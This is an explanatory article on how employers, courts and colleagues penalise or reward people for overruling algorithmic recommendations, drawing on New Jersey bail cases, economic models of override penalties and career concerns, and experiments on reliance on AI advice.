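# How organisations punish or reward people for overruling algorithmic recommendations

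## What counts as punishing or rewarding someone for overruling a machine?

Judges, doctors, insurance reviewers, shop managers and military officers increasingly make decisions with advice from software. The software recommends an action, such as jailing a defendant before trial or denying a claim, and a person accepts or overrules it. That choice can affect how the person is treated afterwards. An employer may withhold a bonus, or a higher court may demand an explanation, and people who expect such treatment take it into account the next time. Much of the evidence comes from American bail hearings, partly because, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on courts, whether defendants fail to appear or offend again gives researchers a clearer benchmark than most legal decisions offer.

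### One bail hearing

In August 2017 a New Jersey judge had to decide whether Jonathan Mercedes should wait for his trial in jail. Police had charged him over a road-rage shooting and, separately, over 349 bags of heroin in a car he was driving. For each set of charges, court staff had run the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a scoring tool that uses nine facts, including age, earlier convictions and missed court dates. It rates a defendant's risk of failing to appear and risk of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6. On the heroin charges Mercedes scored 5 and 6. The reports on both sets of charges recommended against release.

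The judge had information that the scores left out. The high numbers in the heroin report came largely from a "pending charge" for the shooting, for which Mercedes had not yet been arrested. The judge thought the identification evidence in the shooting looked weak, and Mercedes had a young child and ties to the area. The judge therefore "look[ed] behind the numbers" and ordered release with regular check-ins, as Chief Justice Rabner (2018) later recounted in *State v. Jonathan Mercedes*.

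The prosecutors appealed, and a first appeal court upheld the release in a brief order. The state's Supreme Court kept Mercedes in jail while it considered the case, then sent it back in May 2018. Rabner wrote that the judge was right about the pending charge, because the tool's input was wrong and the judge had corrected it. But Rabner faulted the judge for counting two drug convictions as one, giving little weight to nine missed court dates, and discounting the drug evidence because of doubts about an informant.

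The judge was not punished in any obvious sense for overruling the tool, since an appeal is not a sanction and the criticism concerned the judge's reasoning. But the same opinion covers a second defendant, Hassan Travis, whose judge followed a recommendation against release. That judge gave several reasons, including the recommendation itself, which a court rule at the time allowed judges to treat as sufficient evidence for detention. Agreeing with the tool therefore gave this judge a ready-made justification, which the judge who overruled it had to develop independently. The Supreme Court then narrowed the rule so that a recommendation based only on the type of charge can no longer justify detention by itself, except for murder and crimes that carry a life sentence.

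### Predictions, recommendations and overrides

Travis's report shows why a prediction and a recommendation need separate names. His scores predicted how likely an outcome was, and both were 1 out of 6, the lowest possible. But the report recommended that he stay in jail, because New Jersey officials had drawn up a framework in which a first-degree robbery charge produces that advice whatever the score. A recommendation proposes an action, and somebody has to choose which action goes with which prediction. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, calls a recommendation a "normative mapping from predictions to actions" and adds that identical predictions are consistent with many different recommendations.

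Suppose policymakers think that releasing someone who then offends or absconds is three times as bad as jailing someone who would have behaved. Release is then the better choice whenever the risk is below 25%, so a defendant with a 20% risk gets a "release" recommendation. If they think releasing the wrong person is nine times as bad, the threshold drops to 10% and the same defendant, still with a 20% risk, gets "detain".

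The line can also move for political reasons. New Jersey Courts' *Directive #08-22* records that legislators now require court staff to recommend against release for certain gun charges. Other places use the same scoring tool, the PSA, differently. Under the *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* from APPR, the project that supports courts in using the PSA, local officials draw up a grid that turns scores into conditions of release, such as monthly check-ins. The standard grid has no "detain" option.

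An override is a human decision that goes against the machine's recommendation, in either direction. (Probation researchers often keep "override" for harsher departures and call milder ones "underrides".) Adherence is the share of cases in which people decide as the machine recommends. *Examining Adherence to the Public Safety Assessment and Release Conditions Matrix* (Bechtel, Grodensky and colleagues, 2024) measured adherence in a large south-eastern US county, where court officers worked from the tool and could add their own recommendation to detain. Across 8,486 cases, judges adhered in 53%. They released 55% of the people whom the officers wanted detained, and detained 19% of those whom the officers wanted released. An adherence rate does not measure who was right, since a court could reach 53% by judging carefully or by deciding almost at random.

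An override is usually right because the human has private information, meaning knowledge about the case that the machine lacks. This information can support a harsher or a more lenient decision than the machine recommends. In *State v. C.W.* (2017), the New Jersey Appellate Division observed that a defendant's low risk scores ignored the several years he had spent in a juvenile facility, which had presumably left him few chances to miss a court date. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give remorse and a gang tattoo as examples of what only the judge can notice. They distinguish these from noise, such as a defendant's demeanour or the judge's own tiredness, which also sways the judge but carries little or no information. In practice the two are hard to tell apart. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, surveyed the judges of one mid-Atlantic city and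 found that those whose overrides beat the algorithm put great weight on mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker judges put far more weight on demographic facts such as race.

Finally, cover is the protection from blame that a person gains by following the recommendation. Albright (2024) uses the phrase "reputational cover" in an earlier draft. If a recommended release goes wrong, some of the blame moves to whoever designed the recommendation. Albright uses this to explain why Kentucky judges became more lenient once the state recommended leniency.

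### Four outcomes and a neutral employer

A person can follow or overrule the recommendation, and the result can be good or bad, which makes four combinations. A neutral employer, who cares about good decisions and has no stake in whether people agree with the software, would respond to them roughly as follows.

| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| **Followed the recommendation** | Gives ordinary credit, if the person actually looked at the case | Asks whether the person had information pointing the other way and ignored it; "the tool said so" is no complete answer |
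| **Overruled the recommendation** | Gives the same credit, after asking whether the reasons were sound or the person was lucky | Asks what the person knew at the time; imposes no penalty if the reasons were good |

The neutral employer asks much the same question in every cell. Comparing the two rows within a column tests for bias. A penalty punishes overruling, and a benefit rewards it, if someone who had followed the recommendation with equally good reasons and the same result would not have received the same treatment. Firing a doctor for a careless override does not punish overruling if the hospital also fires doctors who follow the software just as carelessly.

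An employer can push people towards following the machine without a rule requiring it, by treating just one cell of this table differently. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models an extra personal loss that people suffer when they take a risk against the machine's advice and it turns out badly. The judge in the earlier example counts a needless detention as one unit of harm and a bad release as three, and so releases defendants whose risk is below 25%. After the hearing, the judge puts one defendant's risk at 20% and would release. But if the tool recommends "detain" and the judge expects a failed release against that advice to bring another two units of trouble, the threshold falls to about 17%. The judge then detains the defendant, while still putting the risk at 20%.

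Ordinary habits can supply those two units. A manager might open a file only when an override has failed. A chief might ask "why did you ignore the system?" after a loss but never "why did you go along with it?" Even the design of a form may matter. APPR's *Responsible Use of the PSA* advises courts not to use orange or red in their grids, because those colours can needlessly alarm the people deciding. Workload probably has some of the same effect. *Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) describes employees who must decide faster once the software arrives, must also check its suggestions, and remain responsible for the outcome. If checking and disagreeing takes longer than agreeing, a quota of cases per hour penalises overrides, though nobody designed it to.

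Another difficulty is that organisations can often check only one kind of decision against its result. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a Kentucky man who spent 83 days in jail before trial because he could not pay the $7,500 bail his judge had set. Nobody can find out whether he would have come to court if the judge had released him. Similarly, a lender who refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Because of it, an employer who reacts only to visible failures will punish a judge more harshly for releasing against advice than for detaining against advice, even if the employer has no prejudice about machines.

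### How the consequences arrive

Consequences reach the decision-maker through several channels, and most organisations use more than one.

- Bonuses. If part of a worker's pay depends on adherence, every override costs money, including the correct ones.
- Promotion. A superior reads the record and forms a view of the person's judgement. Nobody has to mention the software for it to affect that view.
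- Audits. McLaughlin and Spiess note that bad outcomes can trigger extra scrutiny, and that a decision which went against a recommendation is likely to look worse under it.
- A demand for written reasons, which costs time and creates a document for others to criticise.
- Discipline, up to dismissal. Software makes this easier, because it can log each disagreement.
- Lawsuits. A doctor facing a malpractice claim has to show that the treatment did not depart from accepted practice, and an algorithmic standard may come to stand for accepted practice. An unnecessary test, by contrast, seldom leads to court.
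- Reputation. A manager whose new employee disappoints can explain the hire more easily if the screening software liked the candidate as well.
- After-action reviews. An after-action review is a structured discussion, held after an event, of what people intended, what happened and why. It ends with what to change next time.

These channels do not all apply to the same part of the table. A lawsuit belongs in the bad-result column, while a bonus for adherence or a form to fill in applies to the whole "overruled" row, whatever the result. McLaughlin and Spiess treat this second kind as a separate case in their model, where a person may follow a recommendation they are certain is wrong because deviating carries a penalty even if it leads to a good result.

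Having to give written reasons for overruling a recommendation discourages a judge from doing so only if following it would take less writing. The New Jersey Revised Statutes (2021) require a judge who departs from the recommendation when setting terms of release to explain why in the release document. The Supreme Court of New Jersey enforced this in *State v. Baker* (2017), sending a case back because a judge had released a defendant against advice without a written explanation, even though the New Jersey Appellate Division (2017) had already upheld the decision itself. But the state's section on detention orders (2023) also requires written findings and reasons for every detention. Under these two provisions, a judge who receives a "detain" recommendation has to give written reasons whether or not they follow it, while a judge who receives a "release" recommendation has to do so only if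 they overrule it. The writing requirement therefore favours release, though it would favour detention in a system that asked for reasons only when a judge released someone.

### Learning to conform

Antonio Salinas, a US Army officer, and David Gioe, a scholar of war studies, wrote for the Modern War Institute in December 2025 that "commanders will learn to conform" if promotion, evaluation and after-action processes punish deviation from algorithmic recommendations. They add that bold judgement can survive where institutions reward informed risk-taking and honest failure. They illustrate their argument with famous battles but do not measure what officers do.

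Salinas and Gioe object to punishing deviation "even when outcomes justify it", but by the standard of the four-cell table, outcomes can't justify an override. Whether an override was sound or reckless doesn't depend on whether it succeeded. Judging a decision by a result the person could not have known is called outcome bias, and it can lead to undeserved credit for people who overrule machines as easily as undeserved blame.

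Workers can also face pressure to overrule the software, because an employer may wonder why it needs someone who always agrees with it. In the formal model of *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024), less skilled workers sometimes override an algorithm that is better than they are to convince the manager that they are needed. People do often overrule algorithms. Vaughn and Williams found that departures from the PSA were common in detention hearings, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report high rates of judicial override in the research they reviewed, though they found little evidence on when those overrides improve decisions. These findings may not apply to other workplaces, since a claims reviewer on a short contract may well be easier to frighten than a judge.

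Conformity does harm only where the human has something to add. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) argues that individual judgement matters most when highly relevant information, including morally relevant information, is not readily available to the algorithm. Where a person has no such information, or misuses it, a nudge towards the recommendation improves decisions. Angelova and her co-authors found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10% did better. A penalty that stopped all of these judges from overriding would have prevented many mistakes, but it would also have lost the judgement of the few who could see what the tool had missed.

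## Why would someone follow a recommendation they believe is wrong?

The judge in the earlier example detained a defendant they would rather have released, because they would have been penalised more for a failed release if it went against the recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess's full model shows which cases such a penalty changes and by how much. People also follow doubtful advice to appear competent, or because they never did the checks that would have exposed the error.

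### The price of a mistake against advice

In the model, a person chooses between a safe action and a risky one. For a bail judge, detaining is safe and releasing is risky. Detaining someone who would have behaved does society harm c_I, and releasing someone who absconds or offends does harm c_II. The judge cares about both harms, and also suffers a personal loss after overriding the tool and being wrong. That loss is Δ_II for a failed release after a "detain" recommendation, and Δ_I for a needless detention after a "release" recommendation. The judge suffers no personal loss if the override turns out well.

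Let p be the judge's estimate of the chance that the defendant will abscond or offend. With no recommendation, the expected loss is p × c_II from releasing the defendant and (1 − p) × c_I from detaining them. The two are equal when p = c_I/(c_I + c_II), and the judge releases anyone whose estimated risk is at or below that level.

A "detain" recommendation raises the judge's cost of a failed release to c_II + Δ_II, which lowers the threshold to c_I/(c_I + c_II + Δ_II). A "release" recommendation raises the cost of a needless detention to c_I + Δ_I, so the threshold rises to (c_I + Δ_I)/(c_I + c_II + Δ_I). With c_I = 1, c_II = 3, Δ_II = 2 and Δ_I = 1, the results are:

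| | Judge's cost of a failed release | Judge's cost of a needless detention | Judge releases up to a risk of |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No recommendation** | 3 | 1 | 1/4 = 25% |
| **"Detain"** | 5 | 1 | 1/6, about 17% |
| **"Release"** | 3 | 2 | 2/5 = 40% |

These thresholds apply to the judge's estimate once the judge has seen the recommendation. Suppose the judge's estimate is 15% after the court hearing. The tool then recommends "detain", and the judge raises the estimate to 20% because the tool may have picked up a pattern that the judge missed. This is ordinary learning, and it would not by itself lead the judge to jail the defendant.

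The judge releases defendants whose risk they estimate at below 17% and keeps those above 40% in jail, whatever the tool recommends. Between those figures, the judge follows the tool's recommendation. A defendant at 20% with a "detain" recommendation stays in jail, while one at 35% with a "release" recommendation goes home. The judge thinks both decisions are wrong and that the released defendant is the more dangerous of the two.

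In the same range, the judge's private information doesn't affect the decision. Suppose an employer promises in court to keep the defendant's job open, and the judge's estimate drops from 35% to 20%. This testimony would get the defendant released if there were no penalties, but penalties leave the decision unchanged because both estimates are between 17% and 40%. Because the decision is the same, nobody reading the court's records could tell that the judge had learned anything.

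Penalties of this kind do the most harm in uncertain cases. A judge who is sure how a defendant will behave runs no risk of a mistake, so she overrules the tool freely. As the penalties grow without limit, she overrules it only when she is certain. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that giving a recommendation can then be worse than giving none, because a well-informed person may follow a tool that uses poor information.

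A fixed burden on every override, such as a form to fill in, can deter even a judge who is certain the recommendation is wrong. If the burden of each release against advice is half a unit, the threshold for release after a "detain" recommendation falls from 25% to 12.5%. If the burden is more than one unit, the judge never releases against advice.

The 40% in the table is probably too high for real bail courts, because needless detentions rarely come to light and judges seldom incur the penalty Δ_I. If Δ_I is zero, the threshold after a "release" recommendation returns to 25%, and penalties can only make judges more likely to detain. That seems to conflict with the greater leniency that Albright found in Kentucky. The two are compatible if judges already expect two units of blame for any failed release, and a "release" recommendation gives them cover by removing that blame. Their threshold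 would then rise from 17% without advice to 25% with the recommendation.

The model can apply even when nobody imposes a penalty, so an employer could abolish every sanction and still see too few overrides. McLaughlin and Spiess derive the same behaviour from loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. They assume that people treat the recommended action as their starting point and count anything worse as a loss. A judge who feels losses twice as strongly as gains would behave as if Δ_I were 1 and Δ_II were 3.

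### Redesigning the advice

McLaughlin and Spiess take the penalties as given and propose changes to the tool. If judges are afraid to release defendants against a "detain" recommendation, the tool should recommend "detain" less often. It could also include a "don't know" option, which would let the judge decide without overruling a recommendation. Where a tool gives a risk score instead of a recommendation, the designer could withhold middling scores, which carry little information but still make people feel pressured.

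Moving the tool's cut-off helps little in the paper's simplest example, where the judge and the tool each see one random number between 0 and 1, and the defendant misbehaves if the two add up to at least 1. With the harm values used above, a judge working alone causes 375 units of harm per thousand defendants. A "detain" or "release" recommendation reduces this to about 188 if it carries no penalties, and to 202 if it does. Moving the cut-off to its best position reduces the 202 by only about 0.3, partly because both recommendations carry penalties here, and giving one less often means giving the other more often.

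Adding "don't know" as a third message reduces the harm to 131. Most of that reduction has little to do with fear, because three messages can convey more information than two. The same change would reduce the harm from 188 to 125 with a judge who feared nothing.

Each remedy has further limits. If the tool recommends detention less often, each such recommendation becomes a stronger warning, so judges are more likely to follow it. Where legislators dictate the recommendation, as New Jersey's did for certain gun charges, the designer can't change it. Letting the tool answer "don't know" helps only if nobody later asks why the judge released someone the tool had not cleared. Withholding scores discards information, and in a workplace without penalties it makes decisions worse.

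It may also be the wrong solution where people trust software too little. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave AI predictions too little weight, mostly because they overrated their own information. The best policy in the experiment let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and left the uncertain ones to people, who were shown its prediction.

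The penalty can be worth keeping if the judge and the public disagree about how bad each mistake is, although in the model they agree. Suppose the public counts a failed release as three times as bad as a needless detention, and so wants defendants released up to a risk of 25%. The judge counts it as nine times as bad and releases only up to 10%. A penalty for needless detentions against "release" advice, set at twice the judge's own loss from a needless detention, would raise the judge's threshold to 25%. The judge would then follow "release" advice they believe is wrong when the risk is between 10% and 25%, and the public would be better off.

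### Looking able

A judge who has a secure job and faces no audits may still want to seem competent. Economists call this a career concern. People with career concerns make choices that lead employers to think well of them, even when other choices would serve the employer better. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed that managers with such concerns can rationally copy each other's investments and ignore what they privately know.

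In Scharfstein and Stein's model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest, each with a private hunch about the project. Able managers' hunches carry information and poor managers' hunches are noise, but nobody, including the managers, knows who is able. Potential employers see both choices and the result. Scharfstein and Stein assumed that able managers tend to notice the same things and therefore tend to be wrong together. Disagreement therefore makes it look more likely that one of the managers is poor, whereas two managers who fail together can blame something that would have fooled anyone. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, sums this up as "share the blame".

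Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on the paper, showed that copying doesn't depend on able people making the same mistakes. Suppose 60% of projects succeed and a typical manager's hunch is right 70% of the time. The first manager invests, which reveals a hunch that the project will succeed and raises the chance of success to 78%. The second manager has a hunch that it will fail, which brings the chance back to 60%. Success is still more likely than failure, so the second manager has the best chance of looking right by investing too. But if a failure loses twice what a success earns, investing at 60% loses money on average, and the firm would want this manager to refuse.

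Much the same could happen if software took the first manager's place, provided the employer can see the recommendation and usually trusts it. A worker who disagreed with it would look right more often by going along. But employers may also compare the worker with the software and wonder which has the better judgement.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution and Persuasion*, built a model around that comparison, using doctors as their main example. Sometimes a doctor and an AI disagree because the doctor overlooked a mark on a scan that the AI flagged, and accepting the correction does little damage to the doctor's reputation. If both detected the mark but interpreted it differently, a doctor who gives way seems to have the weaker judgement.

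In the model, some doctors interpret scans perfectly and the rest interpret them less accurately than the AI. All of them care only about appearing skilled. If the AI's reasons are visible and the disagreement is about interpretation, skilled doctors stick to their own reading. Unskilled doctors do the same in order to look skilled, although they would be right more often if they followed the AI. If the AI shows only its recommendation, even skilled doctors follow it, because they might have missed something, and unskilled doctors then follow it too.

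So career concerns push people towards whatever they expect an able colleague to do. This can mean overruling the machine, as the weaker workers do in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*. Li and colleagues find that hiding the AI's reasons improves accuracy only when skilled doctors are rare enough, because skilled doctors lose details they could have used. An unskilled doctor who follows the AI without seeing its reasons is also making the more accurate choice. The second manager is the only person in these models who goes along with a colleague or a machine knowing that doing so is bad for the employer.

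### The cost of checking

Some people who approve a wrong recommendation have no opinion about it because they haven't checked it. They would think it was wrong if they did, but checking takes time, and the better the software is, the less often checking changes the decision.

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, model a decision in which software finds the best option with some probability and a person can also find it by making an effort. Even a person with the final say has less reason to try when the software is likely to supply a good answer. In the simplest version, where the person and the organisation want the same thing, the person makes half of the greatest possible effort if the software finds the best option half the time, and a tenth if it does so 90% of the time. An organisation may therefore do better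 with a less reliable tool if a more reliable one would reduce people's effort enough.

Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested the idea by hiring 181 professional recruiters to screen 44 job applications each for strong mathematical ability. Dell’Acqua could check their choices because the applications came from an international skills survey with test scores. One group had an AI that was right about 85% of the time, another had one that was right about 75% of the time, a third had a perfect AI, and a fourth had none. The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was, and they earned a bonus for accuracy, not for agreeing with the AI.

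Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI followed it in about 74% of cases, while those with the 75% accurate AI followed it in about 53%. The group with the weaker AI also spent longer on each application, about 30 seconds compared with 19. Dell'Acqua concludes that the better AI made recruiters less accurate, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on time. On a ten-point scale that took recruiters' confidence into account, those with the weaker AI scored about 0.2 points higher, a difference of borderline statistical significance (p about 0.05). When decisions were marked simply as right or wrong, the two groups scored about 75% and 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p about 0.5).

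The title also overstates the case. Users of the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters who had no AI, so the experiment mainly found that a weaker AI made people look harder. A recruiter who had fallen asleep and accepted every recommendation from the 85% AI would have scored 85%, but its users scored about eleven points lower because they overruled it.

An employer could pay people to check recommendations, but Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, warns that this becomes much more expensive as the software improves. Suppose that checking an item takes 50 cents' worth of effort and catches any error, and that the employer pays a bonus for every item that ends up correct. If the software errs on one item in ten, checking earns the worker an extra bonus one time in ten, so the bonus has to be at least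 $5. If it errs on one in a hundred, the bonus has to be at least $50. The employer also pays the bonus on nearly every item, including those the software got right.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that if people are paid only for accuracy, the pay needed to keep them checking grows without limit as errors become rarer. It proposes planting errors and paying people to catch them. If 5% of items contain a planted error and each catch earns $10, checking earns an average of 50 cents an item, however good the software becomes. The workers must not be able to tell planted errors from real ones, which is easier to arrange with insurance claims than with court cases.

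Penalties for overruling make the effort problem worse. In the bail example, evidence that moves the judge's estimate but keeps it between 17% and 40% can't change the decision. A judge who knows this has little reason to look for such evidence.

### Telling fear from automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. It can make people follow recommendations as often as fear of penalties does, but it needs a different remedy. Training people to spot the software's mistakes may help someone who trusts it too much, but it won't help a judge who puts a defendant's risk at only 20% and follows a recommendation to detain for fear of being penalised.

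Large effects don't identify the motive either. *The Institutional Window* (2026) cites a finding that correct ratings among inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8% under an AI suggestion. Misplaced trust could explain a fall like that, but so could a novice's reluctance to contradict a system that others respect. Employers and researchers can learn more by changing one condition at a time:

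| Change | Fear of penalties | Automation bias | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ask for the person's own risk estimate in confidence** | The estimate conflicts with the decision | The estimate has moved too far towards the tool's | The person has little to add to the tool's estimate |
| **Hide overrides from the employer, but keep paying for accuracy** | Adherence falls | Adherence stays the same | Adherence stays the same |
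| **Hand the person conclusive evidence against the recommendation** | The person overrules, unless every override carries a cost | The person may still follow | The person overrules |
| **Show the recommendation only after the person has recorded a view** | Little changes | Adherence falls | Adherence falls, because the person has already done the work |

McLaughlin and Spiess cite two studies that made the last of these changes, and in both, people followed recommendations more when they saw them at the start. This suggests that fear of penalties was not the only reason people followed them, at least in those settings. The direction of people's errors can also help distinguish fear of penalties from automation bias. Penalties push hardest towards the action whose failures nobody sees, such as detention, while automation bias should pull people towards "release" as readily as "detain".

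Loss aversion makes people act against their own estimates even in private, so hiding overrides from the employer would not change that part of their behaviour. Visibility can also make people follow recommendations less. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports an experiment that randomly varied whether evaluators could see how much workers relied on an AI. Workers used the AI less when they knew evaluators could see this. They worried that relying on it would suggest a lack of confidence in their own judgement.

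## Why would someone overrule a recommendation they believe is right?

Workers may overrule an algorithm's recommendation even when they think it is right, because they worry about how relying on software makes them look. Gregory Weitzner of McGill University models this formally in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*.

### Overruling as proof of skill

A worker in the model forecasts which of two equally likely outcomes will happen, such as whether a firm's cash flow will rise or fall. The worker has a private hunch and also sees the machine's forecast. Half of all workers are skilled, and each worker knows whether they are, but the manager doesn't. The manager sees both forecasts and later the outcome, then estimates the chance that the worker is skilled. The worker cares only about this estimate because future pay depends on it.

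Suppose a skilled worker's hunches are right 90% of the time, the machine's forecasts 80% and an unskilled worker's hunches 60%. A skilled worker who disagrees with the machine is right about 69% of the time and should overrule it. An unskilled worker who disagrees is right only about 27% of the time (12 times in 44), because the hunch is right and the machine wrong in 12% of cases (0.6 × 0.2), while the reverse happens in 32% (0.4 × 0.8). The firm does best if skilled workers report their hunches and unskilled workers copy the machine. If half the workers are skilled, forecasts are then 85% accurate on average.

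Under this arrangement, only skilled workers would overrule the machine, so a manager who saw an override would be certain that the worker was skilled, even if the forecast turned out wrong. If a worker agreed with the machine, the manager would put the chance that the worker was skilled at 47% if the machine was right and 9% if it was wrong. Every worker would therefore gain by always overruling the machine, even when they privately agreed with it, and the arrangement would collapse because an override would no longer show skill.

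Weitzner shows that the unskilled settle on overruling the machine in some of their disagreements. They do it often enough that an override no longer proves skill, but not so often that it stops paying. With the accuracies above, the model's equations balance when unskilled workers overrule in about 55% of disagreements. The manager's estimates of the chance that a worker is skilled are then:

| | Forecast turns out right | Forecast turns out wrong |
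|---|---|---|
| **Agreed with the machine** | 54% | 13% |
| **Overruled the machine** | 73% | 31% |

An unskilled worker who overrules the machine has a 27% chance of receiving the 73% estimate and a 73% chance of receiving the 31% estimate, for an average of about 42%. Accepting the machine's recommendation gives the same average, so the worker has no reason to switch.

In both columns, overruling earns more credit than agreeing does for the same result. By the test in the earlier four-cell table, this manager rewards overruling, despite having no dislike of the software and drawing the best conclusions the evidence allows. This makes the firm's decisions less accurate. Unskilled workers are right 69% of the time, when they could have been right 80% of the time by copying the machine, and the average across all workers is about 79.5%, slightly worse than the machine alone. Counting overrides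 would not help the manager much to identify skilled workers either, because they overrule the machine in 26% of all cases and unskilled workers do so in 24%.

A less accurate machine makes the problem worse. If the machine is right 70% of the time, unskilled workers should still copy it. But they are now right in 39% of their disagreements with it, so overruling is a better gamble, and they do it about 78% of the time. Such a machine would raise accuracy from 75%, the average of the workers' own hunches, to about 76%, not the 80% the firm might hope for.

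Weitzner adds that skilled workers disagree with a weaker machine more often, so an override looks more like a sign of skill. But in the model's equations, the manager judges the worker after seeing the outcome, and the machine's accuracy then does not affect the estimate. The better odds of being right explain the whole change from 55% to 78%.

### Where the model applies

Workers in Weitzner's model know their own ability, unlike the managers in Scharfstein and Stein's model, who copied each other's investments. This knowledge gives skilled workers the confidence to overrule the recommendation and unskilled workers a reason to imitate them.

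The model also applies only when the manager can see the outcome whichever forecast the worker makes. This is true of cash flow, but when a judge jails a defendant, no one can see how the defendant would have behaved if released. The decisions also have to be fairly rare, because a manager who sees hundreds of results will soon learn who is skilled without inferring anything from overrides.

Letting only the worker see the machine's forecast would remove the incentive to overrule it, since nobody else could tell an override from agreement. Weitzner doubts that firms could keep the forecast private, because the data scientists who maintain the software need to see it and managers would be tempted to look. A firm could also ask for the worker's forecast before revealing the machine's, but the worker's forecast, though honest, would then make no use of the machine's. In the model, pay that didn't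 depend on performance would also remove the incentive, though it might mostly attract unskilled applicants.

### An experiment with visible reliance

David Almog's experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* comes closest to testing this. In July 2025 Almog hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work, to each sort 50 blurred images into categories such as "bear" or "oven". After choosing a category, they saw the recommendation of an AI that was right 85% of the time, and could switch to it. They earned $10, and a personnel specialist's rating affected their chance of a second job at $20. A third knew that the specialist would see only their final accuracy, while the rest knew that the specialist would also see how often they had switched.

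Workers who could switch to the AI's recommendation privately did so on 30.5% of images and were 79.1% accurate. Those whose switches were visible switched on 26.2% and were 76.4% accurate. The visible group was no choosier about which recommendations to accept. When Almog simulated discarding 14% of the private group's switches at random, that group's gain from the AI fell to 20.4 percentage points, almost the same as the visible group's 20.3.

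All the workers knew that the specialist's only instruction was to pick people who would be accurate at the same AI-assisted task. Some also learned that the specialist had heard about their strong records, but this reassurance made no difference. Several said it had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using the AI less.

The workers' fear of being marked down for using AI was realistic, at least when the raters were people like themselves. Almog later asked rehired workers to rate one another, with a payment that depended on how accurate a highly rated colleague was. They still marked down AI use, and three extra switches to the AI's recommendation lowered a colleague's rating slightly more than one wrong answer did.

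The experiment supports the idea that visibly agreeing with a machine can hurt a worker's reputation, but it also suggests that reputation explains only a small part of overruling. When the AI disagreed with them, workers kept their own answer about 44% of the time if the specialist could see them switch, and about 36% of the time if not. Most of the overruling persisted when the specialist couldn't see them switch, even though no worker alone was as accurate as the AI.

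### What colleagues think of people who use AI

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants in total. People expected colleagues to think less of their competence and motivation if they used AI, and colleagues did. In *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, a 2024 poster by the same researchers, observers rated employees who had help from AI as lazier and less competent than those who had help from another source or none.

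The penalty also affected hiring, though it depended on who was hiring. The Lowdown Blog's *Why New Research Reports AI Use Viewed As "Lazy, Incompetent" By Co-Workers* (2025) reproduces results from 1,667 participants who chose between candidates who used AI daily and candidates who never used it. Participants who did not use AI themselves were less likely to hire the daily users.

Doctors seem to judge each other in a similar way. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, asked 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins, an American hospital system, to rate a physician who recommends a new diabetes drug. Each clinician read one of three versions of the case, with the same drug in all of them:

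| The physician in the case | Clinical skill (1–7) | Competence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| **Does not mention AI** | 5.93 | 5.99 |
| **Uses AI to check a decision** | 4.99 | 4.94 |
| **Uses AI as the main aid** | 3.79 | 3.71 |

The skill score includes a rating of how appropriate the recommendation was, which should have been the same each time. These clinicians saw some value in AI, rating its help with accuracy at 4.30 out of 7, a little above the midpoint. But they were volunteers from a single hospital system who answered in August and September 2024, and opinions may have changed since.

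*The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller penalty for software engineers. Reviewers who read identical code rated its writer's competence 9% lower if they believed the writer had used AI, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers.

These studies show that using AI can damage a person's reputation, which gives people a reason to hide their use of it or avoid it. None of them compares a person who follows a recommendation with one who reads it and overrules it, so they don't show whether overruling the AI repairs the damage. The physician who used AI only as a check did score better, which suggests that some show of independent judgement helps. The penalty may also shrink as AI becomes ordinary. *Inspired or entitled?*, a 2026 study of how people react to co-workers' AI-assisted performance, argues that using AI reveals less about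 a person once nearly everyone does it.

### Answering for the machine's mistakes

Following a recommendation doesn't protect the person who accepted it if they are held responsible for whatever goes wrong. Allen and Choudhury's *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience* reports signs of this among 154 computer support staff at a large Indian technology company. The staff volunteered to test a tool that matched each technical problem with a list of ready-made fixes and then ran the one they chose. Its top suggestion was right about 90% of the time, though nobody told them the figure. Most worked on four problems with the tool and the same four by hand.

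| Experience in computer support | Change in share of problems solved when using the tool |
|---|---|
| **Up to 3 years** | 21 percentage points lower |
| **Over 3 and up to 6 years** | 16 points higher |
| **Over 6 and up to 9 years** | 20 points higher |
| **Over 9 years** | 5 points lower, which could be chance |

The gain in the second row disappears when only problems the workers had not already seen are counted, but the gain in the third row remains. Both the newest and the most experienced workers often turned down correct suggestions. The newest tended to give up on problems that took longer to solve, and told the researchers they didn't know enough to judge the tool's advice. The most experienced gave up on problems that took no longer to solve than the ones they attempted.

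In interviews, experienced staff said they knew how the company's systems depended on each other and would be held responsible if a fix brought down a server. "We cannot blindly run the executor script or runbook," said one with 13 years' experience.

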